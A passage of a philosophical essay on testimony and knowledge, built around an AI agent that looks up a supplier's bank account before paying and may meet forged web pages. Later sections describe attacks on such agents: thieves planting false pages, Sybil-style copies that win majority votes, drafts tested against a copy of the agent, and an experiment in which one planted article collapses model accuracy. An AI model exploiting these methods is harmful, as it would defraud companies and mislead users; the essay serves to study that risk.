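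Tyler Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993) is the most influential modern defence of accepting testimony by default. His Acceptance Principle entitles a person to accept anything intelligible that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. According to a review of his collected papers, *Cognition through Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, much of his work depends on distinguishing entitlement from justification. Unlike justification, entitlement doesn't require a person to be able to cite reasons for a belief.

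Burge argued that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, and that a rational source is a sign that the statement is true. One objection is that lying can be rational. Burge replied that one function of reason is to present the truth to others regardless of one's own interests, so lying partly conflicts with the function of reason even when it serves the liar's interests.

In *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, Graham (2016) accepts the Acceptance Principle but rejects this argument for it. Graham says that reason may well have the function of giving a person true beliefs without having the function of passing them on. Asserting is an action, and someone who weighs honesty against a lie and chooses the lie need be no more irrational than someone who chooses a nap over a walk. Graham also points out that having a function doesn't guarantee reliability, since the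 function of sperm is to fertilise eggs and hardly any do.

These objections are convincing, and the payment case strengthens them because a thief who stands to gain 20,000 pounds has a strong practical reason to lie. Intelligible text is also weaker evidence of a rational author than it was in 1993, since a language model can quickly write large amounts of fluent text for the thief. If people are entitled to trust what they are told, it is probably because of facts about human society that may not hold for an agent reading the web.

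On Burge's wider theory, as Graham explains it, a believer is entitled to a belief if the ability that produced it is working normally and is reliable in normal conditions, which are roughly those in which the ability developed. The believer keeps that entitlement in worse conditions as long as they have no reason to suspect the change, and even a brain in a vat can keep it. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of normal conditions would be its training, on text that people mostly wrote for one another and not to trick payment software. If the comparison holds, the agent is entitled to believe the number in the crowded version as well as the clean one, provided it has no sign of the forgeries. In the crowded version, it would be wrong nine times in ten despite being entitled to its belief. That may be the right account of the agent, but the agent's entitlement gives the company no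 reason to release the money.

### Conditions on the speaker as well as the listener

Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, written in what appears to be English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report, but also has no idea whether aliens tell the truth, keep diaries or write fiction, so believing it seems irrational. This counts against the view that an agent may trust a source by default.

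On Lackey's own view, the speaker must be reliable, and the listener needs some reason to trust the speaker, but only enough that doing so isn't irrational. A small child can meet this weaker demand on listeners, but the finder of the notebook can't.

An example from Sanford Goldberg shows why the speaker matters as well as the listener. Wilma knows that Fred is reliable, and believes him when he tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. In one version, Fred knows this. In the other, he makes it up, which he has never done before, and it happens to be true. Wilma has the same evidence and listens just as carefully in both versions, but she seems to know Barney's whereabouts only in the first.

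Lackey's view implies that in the clean version, the agent may believe the number if it has a modest reason to trust the page, such as a plausible web address. The crowded version is less clear, because the page the agent opened comes from a reliable speaker. Jesper Kallestrup and Duncan Pritchard, among others, hold that testimonial knowledge also requires the other speakers around the listener to be reliable. On that view, the agent would not have testimonial knowledge of the number in the crowded version.

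David Barnett objects to theories that make justification depend on facts about the speaker that the listener cannot detect. Suppose a listener hears about the traffic on one road from Rebecca, who is reliable, and on another from Umar, who isn't. If nothing available to the listener distinguishes the two speakers, it is odd to call only one of the listener's beliefs justified. An agent that relies on two equally plausible pages to pay two suppliers would be in the same position if one page were forged. Lackey's theory may correctly describe which belief is better, but the agent can't use the difference to decide which invoice to pay.

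In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber and colleagues consider how people can rely on one another so heavily without being constantly deceived. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening no longer benefited them. Sperber and colleagues argue that people therefore have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Some assess the source, for example by tracking who has been honest and well informed, and others compare the content with what the listener already believes.

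An agent can hardly tell whether a new supplier's account number is genuine from the number itself, because 9052 is as plausible as 4417. An old invoice would help, since the agent could check whether the account has changed, which is a well-known sign of fraud. Without one, the agent has to judge whether the source is trustworthy.

### Testimony or instrument reading

An agent gets much of its information from programs, which can't be sincere or lie. A payment tool that returns a success message, or a temperature sensor, looks more like a measuring instrument than a speaker, and we trust an instrument such as a barometer because of its record. Fricker excludes from testimony what she calls the barometer approach, in which someone learns about the world by correlating creatures' noises with events, without treating the noises as assertions.

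Burge argued in 1998 that we may trust some computers without first gathering evidence that they are reliable. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a program to prove the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. The program checked 1,834 cases, too many for a person to work through. Burge held that the mathematicians were entitled to accept the result, much as we are entitled to rely on memory in a long calculation, because the program was carrying out their own reasoning. Trust in a thermometer does need evidence, because a thermometer doesn't carry out anyone's reasoning.

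Burge's account fits an agent's calculator well, but it fits a tool that asks a second language model for its opinion badly, because nobody can follow the steps the model takes to reach an answer. Even a transparent program could not find the supplier's account number by calculation alone, so someone has to have recorded it.

Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023) draws on Goldberg's work to describe how trust in a recording depends on social rules as well as machinery. When we believe an instrument, we depend not on one person, as we do when we believe a friend, but on the many people who designed, operate and maintain it, and on their following the rules of their trade. American newspapers of the 1880s and 1890s altered photographs so freely that in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody fakes". Photographers responded by arguing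 about which alterations were acceptable, and in time established the professional standards of photojournalism.

In the payment case, the agent depends on both kinds of people. Its evidence that the page gives 4417 is an instrument reading, which depends on the browser's developers and operators. Its evidence that the account ends in 4417 is testimony, which depends on whoever wrote the page. Reading a bank's database also involves both, but the people who enter its records have employers, training and auditors.

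### Strangers with a motive to lie

Defenders of a default right to trust usually choose examples in which the speaker would gain little by lying. A stranger who gives a tourist directions to a hotel, for example, has no reason to mislead the tourist, would have to lie face to face, and might meet the tourist again.

A thief who publishes a false account number has none of these restraints. Suppose a forged page costs 5 pounds to put up and a successful theft brings in 20,000 pounds. If the thief runs no risk of being caught, forgery is profitable when more than one page in 4,000 succeeds. *Conspiracies and Lyes* argues that because it can be rational for a speaker to lie, it can be rational for a listener to refuse testimony. The agent should give this argument more weight when the speaker has more to gain from lying. Few people would profit from lying about the supplier's opening hours,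 so the agent can reasonably believe those on much weaker evidence than it needs for the account number.

According to the assurance view, a speaker who tells someone something also guarantees that it is true, and this guarantee justifies the listener's belief. Lackey objects that an eavesdropper who knows as much about the speaker seems no less justified in believing what they overhear, although nobody has guaranteed them anything. Even if the assurance view survives this objection, a guarantee from an anonymous page is worth very little, because the agent can't find the page's author if the claim turns out to be false.

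The agent also can't be held to account as a clerk can. A clerk who sends 20,000 pounds to a thief may lose their job, which gives them a reason to be careful. The agent loses nothing, so it will be only as cautious as its training and instructions have made it. If it would believe any page regardless of the evidence, it resembles Quinn in Lackey's example, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes everything Kevin tells him. Quinn believes Kevin's true statement that he is moving to Brooklyn, but Lackey denies that Quinn knows it, because he would have believed it even with overwhelming evidence that Kevin was joking.

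A default right to trust is therefore plausible where most speakers are honest and liars have something to lose, but it doesn't extend to anonymous claims about where to send money. A non-reductionist can accept this limit by treating the high rate of fraud as a defeater, but only if the agent knows about the fraud. A reductionist would forbid the payment until the agent had evidence of who wrote the page, which is the safer rule for this task.

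### Agreement between sources

An agent that doubts a page can look for others that agree with it. Suppose a thief is spreading the false number 9052, and each of three websites would repeat it with probability 0.1. If the sites check the number independently, the probability that all three repeat it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If two of them simply copy the third, the probability stays at 0.1, and the agent learns nothing from reading the other two.

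Usually the agent won't know whether the sites are independent. Let c be the probability that they all copy one source. The probability that all three repeat the falsehood is then

c × 0.1 + (1 − c) × 0.001

If the chance that all the sites share one source (c) is only 1%, the chance that they are all wrong almost doubles, from 0.001 to about 0.002. Adding more sites can't bring it below 0.001, because they would still have a 1% chance of sharing a source that is wrong one time in ten. Past a certain point, the agent gains more from finding out where the sites got the number than from reading more of them.

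We can use the same reasoning to work out how confident the agent should be after the sites agree. Suppose it initially considers 4417 and 9052 equally likely, and each site gives the correct one with probability 0.9. If one site gives 4417, the odds in favour of 4417 become 9 to 1. If three independent sites give it, the odds become 9 × 9 × 9 to 1, or 729 to 1. If all three copied the same source, the odds stay at 9 to 1.

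Agreement on an arbitrary number is good evidence against carelessness, because two people who made unrelated typing errors would hardly ever arrive at the same four wrong digits. But a thief who publishes several pages will put the same account number on all of them, so agreement doesn't show whether the number came from the supplier or the thief.

Sources can also agree on a conclusion while their grounds conflict. Nick Leonard describes two detectives who each report that exactly one person committed a theft. One has evidence that it was Steph alone, and the other has evidence that it was Seth alone. Someone who hears only the conclusion will think the reports support each other. Similarly, two pages may agree that the supplier has recently changed banks but name different banks. An agent that asked only whether the supplier had changed banks would miss the contradiction.

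### How many witnesses are enough

Designers of distributed systems usually assume that at most f machines are faulty and work out what follows, rather than estimate such probabilities. A message conveys only what would be true if its sender were working correctly, which Kuznets calls hope, so a single message that φ is true never establishes φ.

Messages from f + 1 different machines do establish it:

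1. Each of the f + 1 machines reports φ. The receiver may conclude, about each one, that if it is correct, it believes φ.
2. At most f machines are faulty, so at least one of these is correct.
3. That machine believes φ.
4. A correct machine's beliefs are true, so φ is true.

If at most f sources can be faulty, an agent can accept an answer that f + 1 sources agree on, without finding out which of them is correct. For example, if at most two could be lying, three that agree are enough. But faulty sources can stay silent or contradict the others, so to be sure of hearing from f + 1 honest sources, the agent has to consult 2f + 1, and every honest source among them must know the answer.

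The argument assumes that the witnesses report at first hand. Suppose at most one source is faulty, and two honest websites both take the supplier's number from the same trade directory. If a thief has altered the directory, both websites will repeat the thief's number. The agent has its f + 1 = 2 agreeing witnesses, only one source is faulty, and the number is wrong. Schlögl and Schmid (2023), in *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, point out that a single faulty machine anywhere in a chain of relayed reports leaves the receiver with nothing to infer from that chain. They prove that the receiver can believe the claim if it arrives through enough chains with no machine in common. It needs more than

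f − |F|

such chains, where F is the set of machines that it already believes to be faulty, and none of the chains may pass through a machine in F. If up to three sources may be faulty and the agent has already identified one of them, it needs three separate chains that avoid that source.

Schlögl and Schmid's theorem also applies only to claims that stay true once they are true. "The supplier's account ends in 4417" can stop being true if the supplier changes banks, and several honest sites might all still give the old number. The agent should ask its sources for dates as well as numbers, because a dated claim such as "On 3 March, the supplier gave an account number ending in 4417" stays true.

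Treating every faulty sender as completely unpredictable can also waste information, because a listener can learn from a liar whose habits are known. Kuznets describes a more general notion, called creed, for senders of several known types. One example is Raymond Smullyan's puzzle about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. One islander says of herself and a companion, "At least one of us is a knave." She can't be a knave, because then her statement would be true. So she is a knight, and her companion must be the knave.

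We can apply this to a page that gives the supplier's account as ending in 9052. A thief who wants the money will publish an account that they can draw on. If only the supplier or such a thief could have written the page, the agent may conclude:

(the supplier wrote it → the supplier's account ends in 9052) and (a thief wrote it → the thief's account ends in 9052)

This gives the agent more than hope would, and a bank investigating the fraud would find it useful. But the agent still can't tell from it whose account it is about to pay.

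### One attacker with many names

The rule about f + 1 witnesses requires a limit on the number of faulty witnesses. According to *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems*, such a limit is meaningful when the set of machines is fixed, each machine has its own identity, and a faulty machine cannot impersonate another. An aircraft's flight computers can meet these conditions because the manufacturer installed each one, but websites don't because anyone can create more of them.

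In 2002 the computer scientist John Douceur used the name "Sybil attack" for an attack in which one attacker pretends to be many participants. If the company allows for f liars and requires f + 1 matching pages, a thief can publish all f + 1. Allowing for ten liars means requiring eleven pages, which the thief can supply for 55 pounds at 5 pounds each. To make the theft cost as much as it brings in, the company would have to require 4,000 matching pages, and few honest suppliers' account numbers appear on that many. Algorithms that combine answers from many sources have the same weakness if they give every page a vote.

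Voting can even make the agent less likely to pay the supplier. In the crowded version, an agent that opens one of the ten pages at random has a one in ten chance of paying the supplier. Suppose a single thief controls all nine forgeries and puts 9052 on each. An agent that reads all ten pages and follows the majority will pay the thief every time.

The agent does better to rely on sources that the thief can't fabricate. If it has the supplier's telephone number from a contract signed before the thief got involved, one call to that number is better evidence than matching pages, however many there are. The call is still testimony, and the person who answers could be lying or mistaken. But to control the answer, the thief would have to corrupt that person or take over the telephone line, which is much harder than publishing another page.

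## How an attacker changes which errors could easily have happened

A clerk is no more likely to mistype an account number on a large invoice than on a small one, but a thief chooses which invoice to falsify. Reliabilists ask how often a method goes wrong, and defenders of safety ask how easily it could have gone wrong this time. Both developed their theories mostly on examples of chance error, such as faulty thermometers and stopped clocks. Their questions are harder to answer when an attacker is looking for the cases where the method fails.

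### Average reliability and the worst case

Suppose the agent looks up 10,000 suppliers, with one search for each, and always opens the first result. One of those 10,000 first results is a forgery. The agent's average reliability is

9,999 ÷ 10,000 = 99.99%

If the forgery had affected a supplier at random, this figure would also describe each search, because each would have had one chance in 10,000 of going wrong. But the thief chose a supplier the company owes 20,000 pounds and worked to get the false page to the top of the results for that supplier's name. The agent's reliability on that search is zero, because it will find the thief's number however many times it repeats the search.

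Let r(q) be the probability that the agent answers query q correctly, and w(q) the share of its queries that are q. Then

average reliability = Σ w(q) r(q)

worst-case reliability = the smallest r(q)

The average is a good guide to errors that occur at random, but an attacker looks for a query where r(q) is low, or can be made low, and where a wrong answer would benefit them greatly.

A company could easily miss this in testing. A random check of 500 of the 10,000 searches would have only a 5% chance of including the bad one. The average also understates the loss. If the other 9,999 invoices come to 200 pounds each, the thief takes 20,000 of the roughly 2.02 million pounds the company pays out. That is about 1% of the money, although only 0.01% of the payments went wrong.

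A process reliabilist could say that the agent's false belief was justified, because looking up suppliers is 99.99% reliable, or that it was unjustified, because looking up this supplier is not reliable at all. This is the generality problem again, but here an attacker has made the two figures differ as much as possible. The harder cases for a defender of safety are the 9,999 suppliers whose pages are genuine. The agent's belief about one of them is safe only if the thief could not easily have chosen that supplier instead. The belief about a florist owed 40 pounds is probably safe, because the thief was unlikely to target so small a debt, but the belief about a builder owed 19,000 pounds may not be, because that builder may have been the thief's next choice.

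### Fake scans and fake barns

Philosophers who discuss deliberate fakes have mostly written about deepfakes, which are realistic videos, made with machine learning, of things that never happened. In *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, Matthews (2023) imagines Derek, a radiologist who correctly concludes that a patient's lung scan shows no tumour. Unknown to him, a hacker has added fake tumours to all the other scans in the batch. Matthews argues that Derek doesn't know the scan is clear, for the same reason that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn. Derek could easily have picked up another scan and formed a false belief.

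The idea comes from a 2019 experiment at an Israeli hospital. Matthews reports that radiologists failed to identify fake tumours 90% of the time, and still misdiagnosed 60% of the faked scans after the researchers told them about the fakes.

In the crowded version of the payment case, all ten pages claim to give the same supplier's number, so each forgery is a wrong answer to the agent's question. In Derek's case, the other scans in the batch belong to other patients, so a mistake about one of them would be a wrong answer to a different question. His belief about this patient is still unsafe, because a hacker who altered every other scan could easily have altered this one too.

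Matthews then reduces the fakes in the batch to one. On Pritchard's account, an error can be close even when it is improbable. A lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, but a world in which it wins differs from ours only in which balls come out of the machine. Matthews argues that the real internet, which contains some convincing deepfakes, closely resembles the batch with one fake. If Derek lacks knowledge in the one-fake case, Pritchard must conclude that people can't gain any knowledge from online videos. By the same reasoning, one forged page somewhere on the web would stop every agent from knowing any supplier's account number.

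That conclusion is too strong. A fake means a particular viewer could easily have been wrong only if they could easily have come across it while trying to answer the same question, or if its maker could easily have aimed it at them. It isn't enough that the internet as a whole resembles a batch containing one fake. The lottery comparison also fails, because every ticket in a lottery has the same chance, while thieves don't choose suppliers at random. With one forgery in 10,000, the agent's belief about the florist can be safe while its belief about the builder is unsafe.

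### How forgeries weaken genuine evidence

Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, explains the harm without possible worlds. Using the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of information, he argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that all videos carry, including genuine ones. We can measure how strongly a video supports the claim that an event E happened by the likelihood ratio:

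P(the video exists | E happened) ÷ P(the video exists | E did not happen)

Fakes make the same evidence more likely to appear when a claim is false, so the evidence supports the claim less. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares and Artiga 2022) illustrates this with snakes. Bright stripes tell a predator that a coral snake is venomous. If harmless milk snakes with similar stripes move into the area, the stripes become weaker evidence of venom, even on a coral snake.

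Suppose the agent finds a notice on a supplier's website announcing that the supplier has changed banks. In a given year, 2% of suppliers change banks, and 90% of those post a notice. If thieves have posted false notices for one in 10,000 of the suppliers that haven't changed banks, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,000, and the notice raises the probability of a real change from 2% to about 99.5%. If thieves have posted false notices for one in ten of them, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, and the probability rises only to about 16%. A genuine notice has the same wording in both situations, but the agent should believe it only in the first.

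Matthews and Kidd note in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes* that Fallis also thinks a true belief formed from a genuine video probably isn't knowledge if the video could have been a deepfake, because the belief is much less safe. The likelihood ratio alone doesn't establish this, because it is an average over a whole population of videos or notices. The rate of forgery for suppliers with large unpaid invoices may be many times higher than the rate for all suppliers.

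### Whether the forgery has to exist

In the near miss, a forger had a false page ready, but the search engine happened not to index it. The idle attacker could forge a page but has no motive to. Neither case contains a forgery that the agent could actually have found, so we need to decide whether a forgery must exist to prevent knowledge. Harris (2022) compares three answers in *Real Fakes*. He calls whatever turns a true belief into knowledge "warrant", and asks when fakes take it away from someone who is looking at something genuine.

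On the existence view, fakes remove warrant only if they exist, are convincing at least to the person concerned, and are relevant to the subject. Lies told on a used-car lot limit what people can learn there about cars, but not about the weather. Harris objects with an example very similar to the near miss. A politician's opponents are about to make a deepfake of the politician using a slur, but cancel it when real footage of the politician doing so emerges. No fake exists, yet people who watched the real footage could very easily have been fooled.

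On the ability view, an error could easily have happened if someone could introduce a convincing fake. If a banknote is very easy to counterfeit, its appearance is poor evidence that it is genuine, even if nobody has yet made a counterfeit. One objection is that we learn from what people tell us, even though people have always been able to lie. The ability view also can't explain why a video of a politician using a slur is more suspect than one of the same politician saying a platitude, since the two are equally easy to fake. In the payment case, the ability view implies that the agent lacks knowledge even in the clean version, because anyone can make a web page.

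Harris favours the propensity view, on which warrant depends on how strongly an environment tends to contain convincing, relevant fakes. This tendency depends on whether people are able and motivated to put fakes in, and on whether others are able and motivated to take them out. Automated systems may also produce fakes that no one has specifically chosen to make. Harris imagines a society of saints with all our technology and no temptation to deceive. They could fake anything we can, but the threat to knowledge there would be much smaller. Fakes threaten knowledge only if they are likely to turn up where people could mistake them for the real thing. If a billionaire filled inaccessible underground bunkers with imitation barns, drivers elsewhere who saw a real barn would still know that it was a barn.

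The propensity view is the best of the three because it explains why a thief's interests matter. But we can assign a propensity only after choosing an environment. That environment might be the whole web, pages that state bank details, or the first page of search results for this supplier. Forgeries may be rare in one and common in another, and Harris acknowledges that the boundaries of online environments are hard to draw. For the payment case, the first page of results is the most useful choice, because the thief had to get a forged page into those results to reach the agent.

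### What keeps forgeries rare

People have always been able to fake photographs. In 1871, after the defeat of the Paris Commune, a revolutionary government, the photographer Eugène Appert photographed actors posing as its supporters, pasted the supporters' heads onto the actors' bodies, and sold the results as records of atrocities. In 1898, film-makers used toy boats to fake naval battles of the Spanish-American War. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, uses this history against the philosopher Regina Rini, who warned that deepfakes would change the kind of knowledge we get from videos. He argues that if deepfakes were enough to destroy that knowledge, older fakes would already have done so. He thinks deepfakes make recordings somewhat less reliable, and that social norms largely determine how much less. He follows Dominic Lopes, who observed that people still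 trust news photographs, although anyone can now alter a digital picture, because the profession punishes photographers who do.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga add other protections, drawn from research on animal signals. Signals tend to stay honest when sender and receiver want the same thing, as a hungry chick and its parent do. Some signals are physically hard to fake. Funnel-web spiders fight over webs and signal their weight by making the web vibrate, and a light spider can't make it vibrate as a heavy one does. Faking a signal may also take more effort or carry more risk than sending it honestly. Other animals may punish cheats, as rhesus monkeys do when they harass group members that find food and don't call.

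An anonymous page listing a supplier's bank account number has almost none of these protections. The thief and the company want opposite things. The supplier's real account number doesn't determine the digits on the page in the way that a spider's weight determines the vibrations of its web. Publishing a false number takes no more effort than publishing a true one. Punishment deters press photographers because they have names and jobs, but a thief can hide both.

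The difficulty of faking film used to protect it well. Hyska, in *Deepfakes, Public Announcements, and Political Mobilization*, notes that silent films typically ran at 16 frames a second, so a forger had to alter sixteen photographs consistently to fake one second. Atencia-Linares and Artiga, and separately Habgood-Coote, cited the skill and time that convincing deepfakes still took when they were writing as a reason for calm. That reason has since weakened. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence, cites research in which people did no better than chance at telling deepfakes from real videos.

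We can calculate how much punishment would be needed to deter the thief. Suppose a forged page costs 5 pounds, as before, and the company detects the forgery before paying with probability q. Let F be what the thief loses on each detected forgery, counting fines and prison as sums of money. The thief's expected profit is

(1 − q) × 20,000 − q × F − 5

If the thief is anonymous, the penalty F is zero, and forgery is still profitable when more than one page in 4,000 succeeds. If F is 180,000 pounds, detecting about one forgery in ten is enough to make it unprofitable. Habgood-Coote is therefore right that sanctions can be the main deterrent, as long as someone can find the thief.

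### Motive, cost, access and chance

In the idle attacker version, the only person able to change the supplier's page might be the web designer who maintains it. The change would take minutes, but the designer is honest and doesn't need the money. Editing time seems the wrong measure of how close the world with a false page is. We don't usually say that every car that passed a pedestrian nearly hit them, although each driver had only to turn the wheel. People's settled characters and interests are part of how things are, so a world in which the designer steals is fairly remote, and the agent's belief is safe.

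This depends on how few people have access. Suppose each person who could publish a convincing false page has only a one in a million chance of wanting to. With one such person, we can ignore the danger. With a million of them acting independently, the probability that at least one wants to is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

An agent that opens only the supplier's own site relies on a designer and perhaps a few colleagues, while one that opens the top search result relies on everyone who can publish a page. With a 20,000 pound invoice at stake, at least one of those people will probably try to deceive it.

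In the near miss, the attacker had the motive, the money and a finished forgery, and the agent didn't find the false page only because it was missing from the search engine's index. How lucky the agent was depends on why the page was missing. The agent was very lucky if the engine indexes nearly every new page, but if a filter removes nearly every forgery, the page's absence was no accident and the propensity for a forgery to reach the agent was low. Harris allows for this by counting people's ability to remove fakes. Pritchard's measure of closeness, which is how little a possible world differs from ours, is less helpful. A world in which the filter fails once may differ from ours as little as one in which different lottery balls are drawn, so Pritchard may have to treat a good filter and no filter alike.

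Suppose there was no filter and the engine just skipped the page. Bogardus would reply that the danger had passed before the agent searched, which is true of that day's search. But the company had to choose its method before anyone knew what the index would contain. If we are assessing the practice of trusting the first result, the near miss counts as a failure, even though by luck it did no harm.

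### When the attacker responds to the method

An attacker may behave differently depending on which method an agent uses, so we can't compare the agent's methods as we would two thermometers, by using both on the same patient. The patient's temperature doesn't depend on which thermometer we use.

Suppose the company announces that it phones the supplier, on a number from the signed contract, before paying into any new account. A thief who hears of this has no reason to spend 5 pounds on a false page, so the false pages aimed at this company stop. The agent's belief about the account number is now safe even before anyone makes the call. After two years, the calls haven't uncovered a single forgery, and someone in accounts suggests ending them to save money. But the agent's answers have been right partly because the calls deterred thieves. If the company stops calling and thieves find out,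 the forgeries will return.

A second company, whose agent never telephones anyone, may have the same protection as long as thieves can't tell the two companies apart. Its agent's beliefs are then equally safe, but the agent deserves no credit for that. The protection disappears once a thief learns which company is careless.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga argue that fakes depend on trust, which limits how common they can become. If milk snakes became too common, predators would stop avoiding striped snakes, and the stripes would no longer protect any of them. Forgers likewise need most pages to be genuine, so in most cases honest and fake signals should settle into a stable balance. They add that receivers can sensibly go on trusting a signal even when most examples are fake, if being fooled does little harm, as with a fake video of a cat. They also grant that a few fakes could be enough to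 end the trust when being fooled does great harm, as with a flower that eats the insects it attracts.

A forged invoice page is closer to the carnivorous flower, but even here the balance may leave room for theft. Suppose a telephone call costs the company 2 pounds in staff time and reliably catches a forgery. On an invoice for 20,000 pounds, the call is worth making only if the chance of a forgery is above

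2 ÷ 20,000 = 1 in 10,000

Thieves who keep below that rate give the company no financial reason to check, and the agent's record stays at 99.99% or better. If they concentrate on a few suppliers, it is well worth calling to verify those suppliers' invoices, but a company that knows only the average rate will not call.

An attacker who knows the agent's method can also design a forgery to defeat it. Suppose that in tests the agent rejects 90% of forged pages. A thief who can run a copy of the same agent writes fifty different drafts and tries them all. If the agent's errors on the drafts are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one is

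1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

The thief publishes that forged page. If the agent treats the same page the same way each time, it will accept the forgery, and we can't use the 90% figure to predict what happens next. Every other company that uses the agent is exposed to the same page.

People's methods have the same weakness when others can predict them. Matthews describes a reported fraud in 2020 in which a bank manager in Hong Kong transferred 35 million dollars because he thought he recognised the voice of a company director he had spoken to before. The voice was a synthetic imitation. Recognising people by voice was a good method only while nobody could copy voices on demand.

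Keeping the method secret would help only until someone worked it out. Designers of ciphers have long followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's rule, published in 1883, that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The telephone call meets a similar standard, because a thief who knows that the company will ring the number in the contract still has to find a way to answer the phone. A rule that pages must look professional doesn't meet that standard, because a thief who knows the rule can make a page that looks professional.

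### Verdicts on the five versions

The table below shows what each position implies about the agent's belief that the account ends in 4417. The entries apply if no one was about to forge a page in the clean version, no filter operated in the near miss, and the thief in the forged-but-true version copied the right number and wasn't about to swap it. For the two safety conditions, "yes" means only that the belief meets the condition. For process reliabilism, it means the belief is justified, judged by the agent's reliability on this search. For Burge, it means the agent is entitled to the belief.

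| Position | Clean | Crowded | Near miss | Idle attacker | Forged but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic: true in every matching run | No | No | No | No | No |
| Nozick: sensitivity and adherence | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Safety for the claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety for the question | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Process reliabilism | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
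| Sosa: true through competence | Yes | Depends on the competence | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Pritchard: safety and ability | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes | Doubtful |
| Fricker: evidence about the author | No | No | No | No | No |
| Burge: trust by default | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lackey: reliable speaker and some reason to trust | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Existence of fakes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
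| Ability to fake | No | No | No | No | No |
| Harris: propensity for fakes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

On Sosa's and Pritchard's accounts, it is doubtful that the agent knows the number in the forged-but-true version, because the agent failed to find the supplier's page and the number is right because the thief copied the supplier's. Matthews and Kidd describe a purer case of luck, in which a hacker adds a fake tumour to the scan of a patient who has cancer. The radiologist correctly concludes that the patient has cancer, but the scan would have shown the fake tumour even if the patient did not. The thief's page, by contrast, would have shown a different number if the supplier's number had been different.

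All the disputed entries for the near miss come from disagreement about closeness. *A Landscape of Tensions*, 3:16 AM's summary of John Hawthorne's views, reports that philosophers who accept safety use very different notions of it. Williamson's notion doesn't settle the near miss, because we may have to decide whether the agent knows before we can apply that notion.

For attacks, we can do somewhat better than that. An insurer could find out what a thief stands to gain, what a false page costs, who can publish one and how often the search engine would show it. From this the insurer could rank the crowded version as far riskier than the idle attacker, without deciding whether either agent knows the number. The ranking doesn't show how small a risk must be before we may ignore it, or whether to count the possibilities that were open before the search engine built its index or only those that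 remained when the agent searched. So two philosophers could agree about every fact in the near miss and still disagree about whether the agent knew where to send the money.

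## What experiments show about agents given fabricated content

In the near miss, a forged page almost reached the agent. Philosophers have to imagine what the agent would have believed if it had seen the page, but researchers can test this by showing a real agent a forged page. The test doesn't measure how close the page came to appearing, which depends on what thieves and search engines do.

Suppose the supplier's account ends in 4417 and researchers add a forged page that gives 9052. The correct answer is still 4417, so they are testing something like safety for the question, meaning whether the agent still reaches the truth despite the forgery. If the agent stops believing 4417 without adopting another number, it fails adherence but avoids a false belief. To test sensitivity, the researchers would have to move the supplier to a new account, update its page with the new number, and check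 whether the agent stops believing 4417.

A forged page does test the sensitivity of a different belief, that the page is genuine. An agent whose trust was sensitive to forgery would respond differently to a forged page than to a genuine one, for example by searching further or reporting less confidence.

### One false article at the top of the results

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four small imitations of the internet, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. GPT-5 wrote the articles about invented people, companies and events, so Shah and Ozgur knew which claims were true in each invented world, and no model could have learned the answers in training. They gave agents a search tool, a tool for opening articles and up to 100 rounds of tool use, and asked 587 questions ten times each under two conditions. In the standard condition, the search tool returned the ten most relevant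 articles. In the adversarial condition, it also put one article that contradicted the true answer at the top of the agent's first set of results. This false article included convincing details, such as invented statistics and studies.

The true articles remained available. Several of them supported each true claim, while usually only the planted article supported the false one. An agent that compared sources could therefore have found the right answer.

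| Model | Correct answers, standard results | Correct answers, one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost everything wrong in both conditions. People who used the same search tool, without knowing which condition they were in, scored 98% and 93%. Their scores show that the answers could be found, but Shah and Ozgur tested people on only a small sample of questions from one world, so this isn't a careful comparison of people with models.

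GPT-5 made about as many tool calls per question with the standard results (6.45 on average) as with the false article (6.61). The models kept reporting high confidence while their accuracy collapsed. Their trust in what they read was therefore insensitive to forgery, in roughly Nozick's sense. An accountant who released payments only when the agent reported high confidence would have had little protection.

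More searching would not always have helped. GPT-5 made 162 tool calls on one question about a series of regulations and still put the events in the wrong order. On another question, o1 made ten calls and replied that the data were incomplete, although several articles contained the answer. That reply counts as a failure in the experiment, but a similar one would do fairly little harm in the payment case, where the agent could leave the invoice unpaid and check with the supplier.

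Shah and Ozgur suspect that models treat a high rank in the results as a sign of quality. They didn't test this by moving the false article down the list or putting a true one at the top, so the article's convincing details may have mattered more than its position. They also gave every model the same plain prompt, without the checks that a company might build into its agent. All six models came out in 2024 or 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them.

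Even for GPT-5, 18.2% is not the accuracy to expect in ordinary use, because the researchers guaranteed that the false article would come first. Let d be the share of questions for which a convincing false article tops the results. If questions in ordinary use were otherwise like those in the experiment, GPT-5's accuracy would be

(1 − d) × 65.1% + d × 18.2%

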